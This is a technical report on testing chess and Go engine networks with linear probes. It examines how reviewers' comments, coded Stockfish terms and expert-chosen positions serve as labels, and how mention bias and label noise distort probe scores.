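# Using strong players' partial judgements to test what chess and Go value networks represent

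## How engines and strong players evaluate a position

Chess and Go engines are programs that choose moves by estimating who will win. The strongest ones use neural networks that learned to make this estimate from very large numbers of games, and they play far better than any human. They give each position a single number, such as a 65% chance that White wins. Strong players also evaluate positions, but mostly in words and one feature at a time, such as an exposed king or a weak group of stones. Researchers have used these remarks, and the concepts behind them, to study whether the networks represent anything like "king safety" and whether it affects their estimates.

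In this report, a whole-position evaluation is one score for the entire position, like the 65% above. A partial judgement is an expert's statement about some feature, area or move, without an evaluation of the whole position.

### Value, policy and search

Most of the research concerns engines modelled on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and shogi without copying human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose to study AlphaZero in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* because any human concepts found in its network could not have come from human data.

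A network of this kind takes in the board as an array of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. After the last shared layer, the network splits into two branches. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network gives the expected result of the game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source Go engine with this design. Its shared layers form a "trunk", and several output "heads" work in parallel on the trunk's final layer. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent chess design whose value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, because chess has draws. The shared trunk complicates any search for concepts, because something a researcher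 finds there may affect the choice of moves but not the value, or the reverse.

Training begins with random weights and therefore with random play. The current network plays games against itself, and every position from those games becomes a training example with two targets: the final result, and the share of attention that the engine's search gave to each move. The weights then change so as to reduce a loss. In Wu's basic form, before his additions, it is

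$$L = -1.5\,\log v\;-\;\sum_{m} s_m\log p_m\;+\;\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the probability that the network gave to the actual result, $s_m$ is the share of the search that went to move $m$, and $p_m$ is the policy's probability for that move. The last term, with a constant $\lambda$, discourages large weights $\theta$. Wu chose the factor 1.5, which sets how much the value counts relative to the policy.

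A game of two hundred moves gives the network two hundred detailed targets for its policy but only one for its value, the win or loss. If the network loses because it rated a group of stones as safe and the opponent then captured it, the result doesn't identify that mistake, and the network may need many such games to learn to attribute the loss to that group. Wu offers this as an intuition, without formal evidence, for why KataGo learns faster when it must also predict the final score and the eventual owner of every point on the board. An engine trained only on results doesn't have these extra targets. Its loss function doesn't require it to evaluate different parts of the position separately, so whether it does has to be tested.

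The network's value is only a first estimate, and engines improve on it by search, the exploration of future moves. AlphaZero-style engines use Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree of possible moves, at each step taking the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far beneath that move, $P(a)$ its policy probability, $N(a)$ the number of earlier visits to it, $N$ the visits to all the moves together, and $c$ a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value enters the average of every move along the path. After many such walks the engine usually plays the move it visited most.

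Search makes an engine much stronger. *Adversarial policies in Go* puts one strong KataGo network, playing without search, at the level of a top-100 European player. With search, the same network is superhuman. So a study of the network alone examines intuition at the level of a strong human player, at least in Go, while the win rate an engine shows its user normally also depends on a great deal of search.

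Stockfish, the leading chess engine, instead combines a small, fast network with a huge search. According to the Stockfish team's notes for version 18, the search covers more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Stockfish reports its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The unit dates from when engines mainly counted pieces, and users now convert it into winning chances. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses a conversion in which an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns corresponds to a win chance of roughly 57% to 61%.

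### The leading engines in 2026

Stockfish 19 appeared in September 2026, and its release notes report a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. (Elo is the rating scale of competitive chess; a 400-point lead predicts about 91% of the points in a match.) Earlier that year, a development version beat a newcomer, Reckless, 59 to 41 to win the Top Chess Engine Championship (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). The usual runner-up is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Monroe and colleagues' design raised its rating by over 100 Elo points and brought it some tournament wins over Stockfish.

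The strongest humans are rated about 3000 on the scale that Monroe and colleagues describe, though the figure varies between rating pools. Stockfish has an estimated rating of about 3650 on a list that rates engines against each other. If the two scales were the same, the best human could expect to score about two points in a hundred games. The scales differ slightly, so this figure is rough, but Stockfish beats any human even on old hardware.

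For Stockfish 19, the developers used a Leela network to rescore all of Stockfish's training positions, hundreds of billions of them. Researchers often use Stockfish to check what a Leela or AlphaZero network represents, but agreement between Stockfish 19 and Leela is weaker evidence than agreement between two engines that learned separately.

In Go, the natural measure of the gap between humans and engines is the handicap stone, a free stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo with a handicap of two stones. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he was given a handicap because humans can no longer compete with the top engines on an even footing. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Guangzhou evening paper 羊城晚报, values the two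 stones at about 17 points. It adds that Shin had five hours a game against KataGo's 20 seconds a move, and that KataGo had to stop computing while he thought. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5. In the official matches played without a handicap, AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017.

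A two-stone handicap is large at this level, and the time controls heavily favoured Shin. Still, a player who can hold a 17-point lead against KataGo understands much of what is happening on the board. His opinion of a position is evidence about it, though hardly enough to overrule the engine's evaluation.

### A review comment and a win rate

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, and whoever ends up with more of the board wins. The liberties of a group of stones are the empty points directly next to it, and a group with no liberties comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning that the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. A ladder is a chase in which one side repeatedly puts a fleeing group in atari, often right across the board, until the group runs out of room or reaches a friendly stone. A move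 is sente if the opponent has to answer it, which leaves the player who made it free to choose where to play next. Players describe neighbouring stones as having good or bad shape according to how efficiently they work together.

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected thousands of reviewed Go games. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, they print one reviewer's comment on a position from a small 9×9 board. The reviewer calls it "Bad shape" and says that if White wants to defend, the solid move is c8, "leaving no weaknesses or sente moves for black". Wu prints KataGo's prediction for a position of his own, that White wins about 65% of the time and by about 6 points on average. The two statements can't confirm or contradict each other because they are about different positions, but they show how differently a reviewer and an engine describe a board.

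The comment covers only a handful of stones near c8, while the 65% covers the whole board. It is also qualitative, so "bad" could mean a loss of half a point or of the game. A number would only partly fix this, since a chess player who says White is two pawns up has not said whether that lead decides this particular game. For checking an evaluation, the most serious gap is probably that such remarks leave out how much a feature matters, because an evaluation consists largely of these weights.

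Reviewers are also selective about what they mention. Tomlin and colleagues found that comments often leave out common structures such as atari, since reviewer and players can both see them, and often mention things that never happened on the board. The c8 comment does the latter to some extent, using the word "sente" to describe moves that Black would no longer have if White played correctly. It is also conditional, since the reviewer leaves open whether White should be defending at all.

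KataGo's ownership map, which predicts who will own each point, is the engine's nearest equivalent to a reviewer's local comment. Its values run from 1 for the player to move to −1 for the opponent. If a reviewer calls a group weak and the map gives the group's points values near zero, the two judgements at least concern the same stones. For engines without such an output, researchers have to look for comparable information in the activations.

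### Linear probes

The standard tool for testing what a network represents is the linear probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from the network's activations. A concept here is a property that players name, treated as a function that gives every position a label, such as "atari" or "no atari" in Go, or a king safety score in chess.

The procedure is simple. A researcher takes a set of positions with labels $c_i$, runs each through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activations $h_i$ at one layer. If the label is a quantity, the probe predicts

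$$\hat c_i = w\cdot h_i + b$$

and if it is a yes or no, the probe predicts a probability

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}}$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make these predictions as close as possible to the labels. The test uses positions left out of the fitting. Tomlin and colleagues fitted a separate yes-or-no probe to each layer, while McGrath and colleagues used sparse probes, in which most entries of $w$ are zero.

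Researchers use a linear probe because a more powerful model could work out the concept from the raw board by itself, and they would learn nothing about the network from its success. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, so when it succeeds, the network's layers must have done most of the computation. Some concepts are simple enough for a linear probe to predict from the raw board, so researchers usually compare its score with those of two controls, a probe on the raw input and a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. A concept is decodable when a probe predicts it better than suitable controls do.

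For quantities the usual score is

$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (c_i-\hat c_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average label. It measures how much of the variation in the labels the probe accounts for: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. For yes-or-no concepts it is AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Say that two positions with an atari score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without one score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs, the position with the atari comes out ahead in five, so the AUC is 0.83. Chance is 0.5.

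Both scores measure agreement with the labels, which researchers call the ground truth whether or not the labels are correct. This matters when the labels come from comments, because a probe scores lower for detecting a real atari that the reviewer did not mention.

### Three separate claims

A high probe score shows that a concept can be decoded from a network, but not that the network uses it. The network uses a concept if changing its internal representation of that concept changes its output in the expected way. Even then, the resulting evaluation may be incorrect. McGrath and colleagues state that their probing measures correlation and gives no evidence of causation, and Tomlin and colleagues make the same reservation about theirs.

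An invented chess position shows that a concept can be decodable from a network even when the network misjudges the position. White is a rook ahead, but White's king has lost its pawn cover, and Black, to move, has a forced checkmate in seven. The network gives White an 85% chance of winning. A grandmaster glances at the board and correctly remarks that White's king is unsafe. A probe for unsafe kings, which has beaten its controls on thousands of other positions, also correctly gives this one a high score, 0.95.

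A researcher then shifts the activations along the probe's direction until the probe's score drops to 0.05, and lets the remaining layers run. The value stays at 85%. As far as the researcher can tell from this experiment, the value head does not use the concept here, and the 85% comes from the extra rook. That estimate is also badly wrong, because Black wins by force.

Suppose instead that the same intervention had raised the value from 85% to 93%. The network would then be using king safety in the right direction, lowering the value by eight percentage points because White's king is exposed. In this position, however, the exposed king should have eliminated White's winning chances entirely. Comparing the network with the grandmaster's remark would not reveal this error, because the grandmaster did not say how much the exposed king mattered.

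Checking whether an evaluation is correct requires an outside reference. For chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, tablebases give the exact result under perfect play. For almost all other chess positions, and for nearly all full-size Go positions before the last stages of the game, the best available check is a stronger engine or a longer search. In practice, therefore, "correct" tends to mean "in agreement with a better player".

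If any single feature were important enough for its label to suffice, the most obvious candidate would be material. Press and Golubev took 100,000 chess positions that Stockfish scored as clearly better for the player to move and 100,000 that it scored as clearly worse. The player to move was ahead in material in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. In that sample, someone who knew only that the player to move was ahead in material could call the position good and be right about 92% of the time. But the sample left out roughly level positions, which are the hardest to judge, and in more than a third of the good positions the player to move had no material lead.

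Material is also an unusually informative feature. Press and Golubev had eight language models propose features as short programs, and kept 192 that held more often in good positions than in bad ones. The median gap between the two rates ranged from 2.5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the language model. Suppose a feature holds in 30% of good positions and 21% of bad ones, and good and bad positions are equally common. Someone who guessed that a position was good whenever the feature held would be right 59% of the time.

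One claim in the c8 comment can be tested against an engine. If c8 was better than the move White played, the engine should give White a higher value after c8 than after that move. The claim only specifies which value is higher, so 70% after c8 and 64% after the played move would fit it, as would 36% and 30%.

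## Probes trained on the words of Go reviewers

Go reviewers have written hundreds of thousands of comments like the one about c8, and researchers can easily turn them into labels for a probe. A position counts as an example of atari if its comment contains the word "atari", and as a counterexample otherwise. Tomlin and colleagues probed two Go networks this way, in the most direct test so far of written commentary as ground truth. Their probes predicted many of the reviewers' terms better than chance, but the scores were modest, which could be due to either the networks or the labels.

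### The Go Teaching Ladder study

The comments come from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer service that ran from 1994 to 2016. Members sent in their games, and reviewers commented on them move by move. The reviewers ranged from amateurs to professionals. They followed written guidelines and had to outrank the player whose game they reviewed, but a beginner's reviewer was not necessarily strong. Tomlin and colleagues collected about 10,000 of these games and used the 9,524 played on full-size 19×19 boards. These contain 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

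To make labels, they took the 30 terms from an online Go glossary that occur most often in the reviews, and recorded which ones each comment contains. They did the same for 60 control words. Half of these are the most common words in the reviews, such as "the" and "move". The other half, such as "hope" and "defending", cover the same range of frequencies as the Go terms. If probes predicted "hope" as well as "ko", their success with "ko" would not be evidence that the network represents Go concepts.

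They also wrote rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly from the stones. The rules define an eye as a connected region of empty points with stones of only one colour around it, and a wall as an unbroken row or column of at least four stones of one colour. These labels depend only on the board, not on what a reviewer chose to write.

One of the two networks learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached a rating of about 1900 Elo on a public Go server, roughly the level of a good club player. The other was ELF OpenGo, a far stronger open-source program trained by reinforcement learning, much like DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Tomlin and colleagues fitted a logistic probe, a yes-or-no classifier, for every word at every layer, counting the raw board as layer 0. They fitted each probe on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until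 every tenth had been used for testing. A word's score is its highest average AUC at any layer.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone that has approached a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| joseki | standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ko | repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| wall | line of stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
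| atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| cut | move that keeps two groups apart | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| shape | efficiency of a group of stones | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| force | demand an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average of all 30 terms | | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average of the 4 rule-detected patterns | | 0.96 | 0.98 |

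The Go terms scored higher than the control words (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵). The rule-detected patterns were easiest to predict from the early layers of both networks, while scores for the reviewers' terms mostly peaked in the middle-to-late layers and, in ELF OpenGo, tended to fall at the end. Because layer 0 is the raw board, a later peak means the network's own computation made the term easier to predict. The imitation network also did better than its untrained control (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶), but Tomlin and colleagues don't give the size of that difference, and they report no such control for ELF OpenGo.

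Some of the high scores may have simple explanations. Pincer, joseki and fuseki are terms for the early part of the game, so a probe could predict them fairly well just by counting stones. Suppose that reviewers comment evenly over games of 200 moves and write "fuseki" only in the first 50. A probe that gave higher scores to emptier boards would then have an AUC of about 0.875, slightly above what either network achieved for that word. The score for ko is partly due to the networks' inputs. The imitation network receives a separate plane of ko information, and ELF OpenGo receives some of the preceding positions, which make a recapture easy to detect.

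At the other end of the table, "force", "up" and "down" have everyday meanings as well as technical ones. "Opponents" reached 0.85 and 0.89 despite being a control word, and in ELF OpenGo only "pincer" scored higher. Tomlin and colleagues suppose that "opponents" tends to occur alongside certain Go concepts. That is plausible, but it means that a high score doesn't establish which concept a probe has found.

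The two networks' scores were almost perfectly correlated across words (0.97), and the average was only 0.02 higher for the vastly stronger network than for the club-level one. Both networks may represent these concepts about equally well. It is at least as likely that the labels limit the score, in which case comments of this kind would be poorly suited to comparing good networks with better ones.

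The results are also only indirect evidence about evaluation, because Tomlin and colleagues studied the networks as policy networks. The imitation network learned to choose moves, which doesn't involve estimating who will win. In ELF OpenGo, some of the layers that predict the word "ko" presumably also feed the value through the shared trunk, but the study didn't test whether the value depends on them.

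### Mention and presence

Reviewers mention hypothetical features and leave out obvious ones, so the labels contain both false positives and false negatives. One of the 30 glossary terms is also an ordinary English word: "me", another word for an eye. Every reviewer who used the pronoun therefore produced a positive label for eyes. The probes for "me" scored 0.60 and 0.62.

Omissions are probably far more common. The most frequent Go terms each appear in more than 15,000 comments, only a few per cent of the total, and a 14-word comment cannot describe everything on a 19×19 board. A comment that doesn't mention atari is therefore very weak evidence that no stones are in atari.

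We can calculate how such errors affect a probe's AUC. Let $\alpha$ be the share of unmentioned positions that contain the feature, and $\beta$ the share of mentioned positions that don't. The true AUC, $A$, compares positions that have the feature with positions that lack it, while the observed AUC compares mentioned positions with unmentioned ones. Assume for now that the errors are random, so that among positions with the feature, probe scores have the same distribution whether or not reviewers mention it, and likewise among positions without it. A random pair of one mentioned and one unmentioned position then falls into one of four cases, depending on whether each contains the feature.

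| Mentioned position | Unmentioned position | Share of pairs | Chance that the mentioned one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| has the feature | lacks it | $(1-\beta)(1-\alpha)$ | $A$ |
| has the feature | has it | $(1-\beta)\alpha$ | $1/2$ |
| lacks the feature | lacks it | $\beta(1-\alpha)$ | $1/2$ |
| lacks the feature | has it | $\beta\alpha$ | $1-A$ |

In the two middle rows both positions come from the same pool, so either is equally likely to score higher. In the last row the labels are exactly backwards. Multiplying across and adding up gives

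$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,A + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac12 = (1-\alpha-\beta)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac12\right)$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that, for any method of scoring examples, random errors multiply the distance between the score and chance by $1-\alpha-\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add to 1, every probe scores 0.5, however good it is.

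Suppose a probe has a true AUC of 0.95, 30% of the unmentioned positions contain the feature, and 20% of the mentioned ones don't. The factor is then 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the observed AUC is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725. A network that represented the feature much less clearly, with a true AUC of 0.725, would get the same score from perfect labels, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

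The same arithmetic applies to the Go results. Tomlin and colleagues attribute the gap between terms and patterns largely to noise in natural language. For ELF OpenGo, which averages 0.70 for terms and 0.98 for patterns, noise could account for the whole gap if $\alpha+\beta$ were about 0.58. That is a lot of error, but it is not implausible when any concept a reviewer doesn't mention is counted as absent.

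No one seems to have measured $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for Go reviews, but similar figures exist for radiology. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists labeled 1,000 chest X-rays from the images, and another labeled the same cases from the written reports alone. The first group found an enlarged heart in 121 cases and the second in 37, with only about 13 cases on both lists. If the image labels are correct, $\beta$ is about 0.65 and $\alpha$ about 0.11. Assuming random errors, a perfect detector of enlarged hearts would get an AUC of only 0.62 when scored against the reports. A perfect detector of foreign bodies and medical devices, which the reports almost never mentioned wrongly, would get about 0.93. So even when careful professionals write the reports, a perfect detector could score poorly or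 very well depending on the finding.

Comparing scores for different words is therefore risky. Pincer outscored shape by about 0.27 in ELF OpenGo, but each word has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the gap might shrink or grow with better labels. Comparing two layers or two networks on a single word is safer. When both are scored against the same labels on the same positions, random errors shrink both scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. If the errors are random, the finding that scores for reviewers' terms peak in later layers should therefore still hold.

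The scores provide a rough check on the assumption. Since no true AUC exceeds 1, the formula limits the observed score to $1-(\alpha+\beta)/2$. Reviewers mention any given term so rarely that $\alpha$ is close to the share of positions that contain the feature. Tomlin and colleagues' rule counts any four stones of one colour in a line as a wall, and most middle-game boards probably have one. If two-thirds of the commented positions did, $\alpha$ would be about 0.67. No probe could then score above about 0.67 on the word "wall" if reviewers chose at random which walls to mention. The probe on ELF OpenGo scored 0.74. Either reviewers use "wall" more narrowly than the rule defines it, or the probe can partly predict which walls they mention.

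### When reviewers mention what matters

Reviewers choose which ataris to mention. Because they are teaching, they point out the atari that the player missed or the one that decides the game. Whether a comment contains the word "atari" therefore depends on the position, so the formula no longer applies.

An invented set of 1,000 positions shows how badly this approach can fail. In 600 of them, nothing is in atari. In 300, a stone or two is in atari, with little effect on the game. In the last 100, a group large enough to decide the game is in atari. Reviewers never mention an atari that isn't there. They mention 2% of the minor ataris (6) and half of the serious ones (50), for a total of 56.

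One probe detects atari perfectly and gives minor and serious ones the same score, so its true AUC is 1. Its AUC against the comments is 0.82, because 344 of the 944 positions where the reviewers don't mention an atari also contain one. Another probe responds only to threats against large groups and gives minor ataris the same score as no atari. Its true AUC is only 0.625, but its AUC against the comments is 0.92. A researcher who chose between the two probes by their scores against the comments would choose the second, which is worse at detecting atari, and a new probe fitted to these comments would be similar to it.

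Formally, if $e(x)$ is the chance that a reviewer mentions the feature in a position $x$ that contains it, and reviewers never mention it otherwise, then

$$P(\text{mention}\mid x) = e(x)\,P(\text{feature}\mid x)$$

and the probe learns the product on the right. When $e$ is constant, the product ranks positions just as the feature does. When it varies, the probe learns a mixture of presence and noteworthiness. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, describe the same effect in photo captions: people write that a scooter is yellow but don't bother to say so of bananas. A classifier trained on captions learns to imitate what people report, and so may miss yellow bananas. In their photographs, the object that captions under-reported most still appeared in them about half as often as in the pictures. The rate for an ordinary atari in a Go review must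 be far lower.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives some conditions under which labels with non-random errors still rank probes correctly. One is that errors become less likely as a case becomes clearer. This reasonably describes an annotator who hesitates over borderline cases and gets the plain ones right. Go reviewers tend to make more errors on clear cases, because they leave out the plainest ataris and eyes.

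Selective mention could also explain why the results for reviewers' terms peak in late layers. Tomlin and colleagues take this to mean that comments describe more abstract patterns than their rules can detect, but it would also occur if the probes were partly predicting what a reviewer would find worth discussing. Reviewers mostly discuss moves, and a policy network's last layers determine its choice of move. This might help explain why "overplay", an excessively aggressive move, scored 0.64 on the imitation network and 0.70 on ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo's input includes recent positions and therefore shows which stone was just played, while the imitation network's input doesn't.

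The mixture is partly useful for studying evaluation. A reviewer's mention of a weak group is some evidence that the weakness matters a good deal, so a probe fitted to comments may pick up some of the importance that the words omit. But the probe gives a single number for the weakness and its importance, and other things also affect what reviewers mention. For example, they presumably explain atari to beginners more often than to experts, so a probe for atari could partly be recognising beginners' games from awkwardly placed stones.

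### Remedies and their costs

Several methods change how the comments are analysed to account for concepts that reviewers leave unmentioned. The best developed is positive-unlabelled learning, which treats positions where a reviewer mentions the concept as positive and all others as unknown. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the field. One of its examples is medical records, where diagnosed diseases are listed but a missing diagnosis doesn't show that the patient is healthy.

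Most of these methods assume that the labelled positives are "selected completely at random", meaning that $e(x)$ has the same value $c$ for every positive example. Dividing the probe's predicted chance of a mention by $c$ then gives the chance that the feature is present. If reviewers mention one atari in 40, so that $c$ is 0.025, and the probe gives a position a 2% chance of a mention, the chance that the position contains an atari is 0.02 / 0.025, or 80%. From the comments alone, researchers can't tell a rare feature that reviewers always mention from a common one that they seldom mention, so to estimate $c$ they must add an assumption or an outside estimate of how common the feature is.

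Go comments also violate the premises of positive-unlabelled learning. The method assumes that every labelled example is a real positive ($\beta=0$), but reviewers often name things that never happened on the board. Their choice of which features to mention also isn't random. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) offers a statistical test for random selection, and *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) describes a method that lets the chance of a label depend on some of an example's attributes. For atari, these might be the size of the threatened group and the player's rank. Researchers have to choose the attributes, and a poor choice would leave some of the reviewers' selection bias in the probe.

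The outcome is also hard to check. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared many of these algorithms under the same conditions and found no overall winner. They also point out that researchers have often tuned such algorithms on validation data with known negatives, which comments alone don't provide.

Misra and colleagues instead trained two classifiers together, one for whether an object is present and one for whether a person would mention it, and fitted only their combined prediction to the captions. This raised average precision in predicting caption words from 34.0 to 36.3 in their strongest setup. Their presence classifiers also did better on independent object labels kept out of training. The same split would suit Go, with one probe for whether there is an atari and another for whether a reviewer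 would mention it. However, many pairs of probes have the same product, so researchers would need some independently labelled positions to check that the "presence" probe had learned to detect atari.

A more reliable method is to show a reviewer a position and ask a fixed list of questions, such as whether any group is in atari, whether there is a ko, and whether Black has a wall. A "no" then means that the reviewer judged the feature absent. *CLEAR* (2025) describes a similar scheme for radiology. For each condition, the radiologist picks one of five labels, from confidently present to confidently absent, and separately marks whether the written report mentions it. This second mark is worth copying because it records what the expert found worth saying.

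Asking experts a fixed list of questions would take a lot of their time. Thirty questions about each of the 458,182 commented positions would require nearly 14 million answers, or about 19,000 hours at five seconds each. A sample of 2,000 positions would take about 83 hours, which is feasible, but it may contain very few examples of a rarer feature such as a ladder. A fixed list also loses one advantage of free comments, which is that experts can raise concepts the researcher didn't have in mind.

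Double annotation is a compromise. Experts label a small sample of commented positions from the board, as Olatunji and colleagues' radiologists did from the images, and comparing these labels with the comments gives estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each term. The researcher can then run the formula backwards:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} = \tfrac12 + \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}}-\tfrac12}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

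The correction divides by $1-\alpha-\beta$, so it magnifies errors when that number is small. In the radiology figures for enlarged hearts, it is about 0.24, so an uncertainty of 0.02 in the observed score grows to more than 0.08 in the corrected score. The correction is also valid only for random errors, and Olatunji and colleagues found that the errors in their labels were not random. In most of the disagreements they examined, the reporting radiologist had left out findings that called for no action, much as a Go reviewer leaves out an atari that needs no comment. In such cases, the doubly labelled sample is more useful when used directly as a test set. Experts may also disagree about vague terms such as "shape", even when they label the same board.

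### Evaluations taken from comments

The work described so far uses comments to label features. Some comments also contain judgements, and a few researchers have tried to extract an evaluation from them. In *SentiMATE*, Kamlish, Bentata Chocron and McCarthy (2019) built a chess program that learned which moves are good from the tone of people's comments on them.

They began with about 300,000 commented moves from an online chess forum and added material from six other websites. One classifier picked out comments about the quality of a move, and another, trained on 2,090 hand-labelled comments, sorted these into praise and criticism. The finished dataset contained only about 15,000 moves, at most around one in twenty of those collected. A third network learned to predict praise or criticism from the board before and after the move, and the program used its output to choose moves.

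The tone classifier correctly labelled 91% of 233 test comments. General-purpose tools do worse on chess because they tend to label phrases like "an attack on the queen" as negative, though such an attack is usually good for the attacker. The new classifier still made mistakes on rare words, such as labelling "Feckless move" as praise. Kamlish and colleagues also tried to grade comments more finely than good or bad, but the results were too poor to use.

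SentiMATE played weakly. It beat an opponent that moved at random in 81 of 100 games, but a program that only captured undefended pieces would probably do as well. Because SentiMATE had trouble delivering checkmate, these games counted as wins if Stockfish rated its position as better after 40 moves. It also won both of its games against a version of DeepChess, an earlier neural-network program, that looked only one move ahead. The experiment shows that the tone of comments contains some information about good play, but gives little reason to think it contains enough to check a strong engine.

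Praise for a move, like the claim about c8, only ranks it against other moves, so it is compatible with any win rate. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) added KataGo's win rates and rule-based labels for five terms to comments from the Go dataset, to prepare a language model for tests on atari and sente. In one extreme training example, the reviewer approves of a connecting move as "Safe" and KataGo gives the player who made it a 1.73% chance of winning, and both may well be right.

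Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to connect comments with win rates directly. They used 3,748 positions from 954 reviewed games and divided KataGo's win rates into ten bins. A small language model read the list of stones and then the comment. During training, they required a linear classifier to predict the bin from the model's activations over the comment. The classifier reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 25.1% on a model trained without that requirement. The lower figure is a weak baseline because 56% of the positions fall into the two extreme bins, so always guessing the more common one would be right at least 28% of the time.

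A comment's activations can also contain information about the stones, because the model has already read the position. Ananthula and Kumarappan therefore swapped comments between positions. The prediction matched the swapped-in comment's bin in 52% to 55% of cases and the original position's bin in about 14%, so it depended largely on the words. Some comments do evaluate the whole board. Five moves into one game, for example, the reviewer writes "I would prefer to be white here", and KataGo gives White about a 71% chance of winning. But Ananthula and Kumarappan had trained the model they examined to link comments with win rates, so its activations are evidence about the comments, not about whether KataGo's value network contains anything like the reviewer's reasons.

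The reviewed games limit what comments can reveal about value. In the 9,398 examples that Chen and colleagues prepared, 45% of KataGo's win rates are below 1% or above 99%, and only 17.5% lie between 25% and 75%. When the win rate is already near 0% or 100%, a reviewer may correctly point out a weak group, a bad cut and a missed ko, even though none of them visibly changes it.

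## Probes trained on coded concepts and expert-chosen positions

Comments leave most of a position unmentioned, so researchers who study chess networks usually get their labels in one of two other ways. They code a concept as a rule and run it on any number of positions, or they have an expert collect positions that illustrate a theme and use those as positive examples. Either way, every position gets a label, but a rule replaces the expert's judgement with a formula, and a collection is usually small and made up of unusually clear cases.

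### Stockfish 8's terms in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues conducted the largest study based on code. Their simple example of a coded concept is a function that returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that evaluated positions with hand-written terms for features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. For each term, the code computes a score for each side, takes the difference, and blends a middlegame version with an endgame version. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, most of them more specific, such as forks, pins, contested files and details of pawn structure.

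They took their positions from 100,000 games in a database of human play, and for each numerical concept used 100,000 positions to fit the probes and another 30,000 to test them. AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations after each of its 20 shared layers. With so many inputs a probe can easily fit accidents of the data, so they chose the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(w\cdot h_i+b-c_i\right)^2+\lambda\sum_k|w_k|+\lambda|b|$$

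where $h_i$ are the activations for position $i$ and $c_i$ is its label. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, pushes most of the weights to zero. They fitted a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, which let them plot where in the network a concept becomes decodable and when.

The controls include the usual probe on the raw board and a probe trained to predict random numbers, which tests whether the method would find a "concept" even where there is none. The network at early stages of its training also serves as a nearly untrained control.

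Stockfish 8's total score was one of the most decodable concepts. Its $r^2$ was very low at the start of training and began to rise substantially only after 16,000 of the million steps. By 64,000 steps, it exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Many other concepts became more decodable at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

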